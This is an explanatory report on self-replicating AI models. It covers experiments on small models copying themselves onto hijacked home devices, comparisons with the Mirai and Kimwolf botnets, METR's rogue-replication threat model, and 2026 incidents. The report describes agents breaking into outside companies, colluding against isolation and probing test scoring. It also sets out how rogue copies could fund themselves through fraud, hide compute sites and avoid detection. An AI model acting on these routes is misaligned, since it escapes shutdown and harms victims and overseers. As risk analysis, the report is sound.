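Several things besides better small models could narrow the gap, though none would make the devices fast. Devices might come with more memory. A replicator could use ordinary code for routine steps and a model only when something unexpected happened, as Tom's Hardware suggests, so most infected devices wouldn't need to run a model. Compromised devices could also download the weights from a public website instead of receiving them from each other.

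### What a large population of boxes could do

Anthropic estimated what would happen if a replicator reached as many devices as the Kimwolf botnet, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. At fifteen devices per copy, it could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, which together would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting 40 H100s costs between $100 and $160 an hour at the prices in Palisade's paper. Anyone with money would be better off renting the chips, so the advantage of hijacked devices to a rogue AI would be that they are free and are hard to find and switch off.

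This is a much smaller threat than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised a month earlier. He said that within a year, AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The study gives some idea of how such a botnet might begin, but Zhou and Freeman didn't show that one could take over anything as well defended as a data centre.

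Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent would need about 6,300 years to set up two million devices at 28 hours each. The spread could be faster because every new copy could help. With perfect doubling every 28 hours, reaching two million devices would take 21 doublings, or less than four weeks. But 28 hours is the best estimate for Qwen3.5-9B, which can't yet complete the whole process. Growing to 133,000 groups of boxes would take 17 doublings. If each group needed Gemma's 71 to 150 hours to set up another, that would take 50 to 106 days, even with no failures.

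Real growth would be slower because some attempts would fail and owners would unplug some of the machines. The slow pace would give defenders days to respond to each new generation of copies, whereas a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes.

The traffic might reveal a replicator here too. Tom's Hardware argues that sending files of several gigabytes to each device and passing every token between boxes would be very easy to detect. An internet provider could probably see this traffic, but the owner of the television box almost certainly wouldn't, because hardly anyone monitors a home network the way companies monitor theirs.

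### The estimate for the end of 2026

Anthropic expects small models to improve quickly. Zhou and Freeman write that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". The Straits Times reported this in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* as a warning that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. The study's claim is weaker, because a model could match GLM-5.2's general capability and still fail to replicate autonomously.

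In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune still reported the estimate as a forecast, with its original conditions. Confirming it would require a model with no more than 30 billion parameters to complete the eight-device test without help from a larger model.

Palisade's results give the forecast some support. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, while its same-size successor produced one in 4 of 31. That difference alone could be luck, since if the two models were equally good, all four successes would still go to the newer one about 9% of the time. But the newer model also gained full control of the target in 25 of 31 attempts, compared with 9 of 25 for the older one, and that difference is much harder to explain by chance.

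There are also reasons for doubt. Zhou and Freeman projected progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of general ability. Small models may improve more slowly at replication, which requires a long series of steps with few uncorrected mistakes, than they do on the index. GLM-5.2 passed only when a way in was left open. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells closed models and the warning is about open ones. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* hints at this by linking the study to the debate between supporters of open and closed models.

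Replication may first become a practical problem somewhere other than on cheap devices. Cybernews quotes the researchers' description of a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, but they also consider a model skilled enough to break into data centres quickly and one that cheats people out of money to pay for computers. Neither would be limited by the television boxes' lack of memory. The first would have to overcome much better defences than those in Palisade's tests, and the second would have to keep finding people to deceive.

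## Evidence from real networks: botnets, incidents and estimates of spread

Criminals have been running software on other people's devices for decades, which gives some idea of how far an AI could spread in the same way and how hard it would be to remove. Two of the largest botnets (networks of hijacked devices), Mirai and Kimwolf, used cheap home equipment like the television boxes in Anthropic's tests.

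### Mirai and Kimwolf

The Mirai botnet appeared in 2016 on home routers, security cameras and video recorders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that Mirai reached about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling about every 75 minutes at the start, and peaked at around 600,000. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. One attack in October 2016 cut many people off from Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours at a time.

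Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but one of them had already published the program and other people were making their own versions. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* (2021), which draws on more than four years of data, still lists those versions among the dominant malware on home devices. Mirai survived because other criminals had a use for it and shops kept selling insecure devices.

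Kimwolf is newer and larger. Its first known traffic dates from 1 October 2025, according to the journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2026). By 17 December the Chinese security firm XLab had counted 1.8 million infected televisions, set-top boxes and tablets (The Hacker News, 2025). Two weeks later Krebs on Security described infected digital photo frames as well, and in January it put the total above two million. The security group Unit 42 has also found a seventh version, whose control system is harder to take down.

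If Kimwolf had started with one device and grown at a steady rate, it would have had to double every 3.7 days to reach 1.8 million devices in 77 days. That is close to the doubling time "of days" that Zhou and Freeman expect of a small AI replicator. The comparison is loose, though, because the boxes didn't have to infect one another. Kimwolf's operators reached many of them through proxy services, which relay customers' internet traffic through other people's homes.

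Both botnets also had human operators who gave the orders and collected the money, and police can arrest operators or seize their control servers. An AI replicator that made its own decisions on each device would have neither weakness. But it would have to do much more on each device than Mirai, which did not run a language model.

### What quarantine achieved

Anthropic is somewhat reassured by how internet providers dealt with Mirai. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the company cites evidence that quarantining infected customers removed 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified them. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) reported these figures in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, a study they did with a European provider that had several million customers.

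Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly divided 123 customers with infected devices into three groups. The provider cut the first group off from all but 41 websites and showed them a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. It sent the second group only an email and told the third group nothing for 14 days. The researchers counted a customer's devices as clean only if they saw no sign of infection for another 21 days.

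| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median duration of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine made a measurable difference, but the email did not. The groups were small (37 of 40 customers against 32 of 43), so quarantine's true advantage could plausibly be anything from 3 to 33 percentage points.

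The 74% is surprising because those customers didn't know that anything was wrong. Switching a device off removed Mirai, and about 37% of the infections in this group disappeared within an hour. In the laboratory, cleaned devices caught Mirai again within minutes. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier phase were infected again over the next five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

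An AI replicator might be harder to remove by accident. If it kept the several gigabytes of weights it would need in the device's permanent storage, it could restart after the owner had unplugged the device overnight. The 74% figure would then be too optimistic.

Even so, the trial shows how much quarantine might matter against something that spreads slowly. Suppose a copy on a single device needs 28 hours to set up another, the fastest time in Anthropic's estimated range for Qwen3.5-9B, and every attempt succeeds. If half of all copies disappear every 66 hours, as they roughly did without notification, about 75% survive each 28-hour round. Each survivor has made one new copy, so the population is multiplied by 2 × 0.75, or about 1.5, each round. If half disappear every 26 hours, as they did under quarantine, the factor is 0.95 and the population shrinks. The faster removal would have had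 little effect on the growth of Mirai, which doubled every 75 minutes.

But quarantine works only on infections the provider knows about. The researchers detected around 150 infected addresses a day on this provider's network by watching for probes sent to unused internet addresses. The reports the provider relied on covered only about a tenth of them. Providers also have little reason to pay for quarantines, because most of the damage falls on the targets of an attack rather than on their own customers.

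Internet providers are still in the best position to act, because nearly 88% of the infected addresses worldwide were on consumer broadband networks. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Anthropic recommends making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world in which replicators never go away.

### What two million boxes would be worth to an AI

The 133,000 copies of Gemma that could run on a fleet of Kimwolf's size would, by Anthropic's estimate, have the computing power of at most about 40 H100 chips. At the speed Anthropic measured on its own boxes, they would together produce

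133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second.

Together the copies would write a lot of text, but each would write only about 25,000 words a day. A task that required 100,000 tokens, each depending on the ones before, would take one copy about three days. Extra copies couldn't shorten it, because the tokens have to be produced in order. The same model running on a data-centre chip at 100 tokens a second would finish in 17 minutes.

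Copies help more when many attempts can run side by side and successes are easy to recognise. If each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving a problem, 133,000 independent attempts would have about a 74% chance of producing at least one solution. If the problem were beyond the model, no number of attempts would be enough. The copies also share their weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote among them wouldn't correct an error that nearly all of them made.

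A superintelligence, by contrast, might solve a problem that none of the copies could. A group can achieve more than any of its members, as companies do, but only if the members can divide the work and check each other's results. Gemma can't yet even reliably finish installing itself on another device. Centrum.cz reports that Anthropic compares such a population of copies to simple organisms or a swarm of fruit flies, rather than to a central superintelligent brain.

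Larger botnets wouldn't make much difference. Nokia Deepfield (2026), a network security business, says botnets from 2016 to 2024 peaked at about a million active devices, but estimates that 100 to 200 million devices are now open to exploitation. If somebody hijacked all of them and they were as powerful as Anthropic's boxes, they would have the computing power of 2,000 to 4,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $60 million to $120 million, which many companies could afford.

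A superintelligence might find a botnet more useful for hiding its traffic and storing backups than for running on. Kimwolf's operators already use theirs to relay other people's traffic, which disguises where it comes from. The weights of a model with 744 billion parameters would fill about 1,500 devices at one gigabyte each, so two million devices could store more than 1,300 complete sets. A model stored this way couldn't run, but it would be very hard to delete, and any surviving copy running elsewhere or any human helper could reassemble it on better hardware.

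### METR's estimate of a rogue population

An AI that could earn money could pay for proper chips instead of relying on television boxes. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by researchers at METR in November 2024, considers agents that do this and operate outside anyone's control. The researchers found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

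METR's example of a source of income was business email fraud, in which criminals impersonate a supplier or manager and ask for a payment. It suggested that a 5% share of this fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Victims reported losses of about $2.9 billion to the FBI in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million. METR's higher figure therefore depends on much of the fraud going unreported, which is probably true.

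The agents would then need processors. They couldn't sign contracts as legal persons, but METR thought they could get around basic identity checks with shell companies, or buy gaming chips from ordinary shops. At $2.50 to $4 an hour, $145 million a year would rent about 4,100 to 6,600 H100s continuously. That many would have over 100 times the computing power of a botnet the size of Kimwolf.

The size of the population depends on how much work each chip can do. Agents running on 5,000 chips would match 5,000 people if each chip did the work of one person, and a million if each did the work of 200. METR's range is so wide because nobody knows how many people's work one chip could do with a model able to run a criminal business by itself.

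METR thought a shutdown might fail because the agents could spread their chips over many small sites. A site with 40 H100s draws up to 28 kilowatts, no more than a small business might use, and 5,000 chips would fill 125 sites. After talking to experts, METR concluded that the agents could probably hide most of their sites if they competently used known anonymity methods. Governments would also have to cooperate, since a raid in one country wouldn't affect sites in another.

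The estimate depends heavily on the 5% share, which is only an illustration. Human criminals would compete for the same victims and could use AI themselves. Banks would respond to a sudden rise in fraud, and each payment would leave a trail that might lead investigators to the chips. A population that lived by crime would be much harder to hide than one that did legitimate work under a false name.

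Agents that are hard to shut down also wouldn't necessarily be able to take over. They might survive in hiding for years while the rest of the world installed better chips. If the world's computing power doubled every year and the agents' stayed the same, their share would fall to about 3% of its original level in five years.

### What has changed since 2024

METR was writing about future models. Even in 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who designed the RepliBench tests for the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that the models they tested were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. A year later, in Palisade's experiment, a small open-weight model copied itself from one country through three others. Models with those skills are now free to download, so a rogue population would no longer have to start with a model stolen from a leading laboratory.

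The memory shortage of 2026 has made chips scarcer for everyone, and hidden buyers who can't sign long contracts would be among the last to be supplied. The shortage probably limits how fast a rogue population could grow more than whether one could exist.

The scenario *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on a well-known AI forecast, predicted that self-replicating AIs would spread without human oversight from the middle of 2026 and cause constant crises. The public record of 2026 includes break-ins by AI agents, but no known population of such self-replicating AIs.

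Critics have focused on Amodei's September warning about a botnet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that experts doubted such a botnet was feasible. After Anthropic published its device experiments, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, finds the threat less new than it seems.

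Other experts took the study more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that he was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

The most common technical objection to self-replication is the size of the models. In Live Science, an expert named Watkins argues that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources. This argument is convincing for hijacked home devices and most office networks, but less convincing for METR's scenario, in which the agents pay for suitable machines and don't have to transfer a huge file undetected.

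Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, says the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* contrasts this with the view of O'Reilly, who compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly is right that the targets were weak, and no experiment has tested Ladish's claim. Palisade showed that a model could make three copies of itself, but it didn't ask defenders to find them.

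### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

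OpenAI was running these agents for its own test, so hundreds of them could act together without replicating. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure*. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's working systems. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that software produced by one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

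Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but laboratories carry out enormous numbers of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 21 incidents. The rate could be very different outside these tests, many of which told models to break into something.

None of these findings describes a model's weights leaving a laboratory, or a copy of a model keeping itself running on outside machines. The agents acted on other organisations' systems, but their models ran on computers the laboratories controlled, so a laboratory could stop the agents by stopping the models. Software the agents left on an outside system might keep running, but without a model it would be ordinary malicious software.

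These findings don't prove that no copy has ever escaped. The investigators were examining particular break-ins, and Anthropic reviewed only its own test runs, not what other people have done with open-weight models. The incidents do show that agents can get into outside systems without their developers intending it. The Fudan tests left out this part of replication, though the agents in these incidents didn't go on to the other parts.

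### What nobody may have noticed

People usually discover a botnet because it attacks someone. Kimwolf's operators sent 1.7 billion attack commands in three days in November 2025, according to The Hacker News. Despite this visible activity, where the botnet turned up still surprised people, who might have expected few television boxes in offices. The security firm Infoblox found that nearly a quarter of its customers had devices on their networks that had looked up an internet address connected with Kimwolf, Krebs on Security reported.

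Older botnets were easier to count because their devices were directly reachable from the internet. Nokia Deepfield points out that many of today's infected devices sit behind home routers and mostly make only outgoing connections, so researchers can't find them by scanning. A replicator that attacked nobody and searched for new devices slowly would leave researchers even less evidence.

The absence of sightings is much better evidence against large populations than small ones. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of being recognised and reported. A population of 1,000 would almost certainly be discovered within a year, but one of 50 would have about a 60% chance of going unnoticed.

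Some copies would also be much smaller than those defenders are looking for. An agent that relies on a model on a company's servers can copy just its instructions and notes, which may total only about 50 kilobytes, too little to trigger an alarm for large file transfers. The company providing the model could cut the agent off, but it would first have to distinguish the agent's requests from those of its paying customers.

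Disclosure is incomplete too. Anthropic's tests dated back to April, but the public learned of the three break-ins at the end of July, after the company had searched its records. A laboratory that hasn't made a similar search may not know what its agents have done. Someone who started an open-weight agent on a rented server and lost track of it might not know it was still running, and might have no duty to tell anyone.
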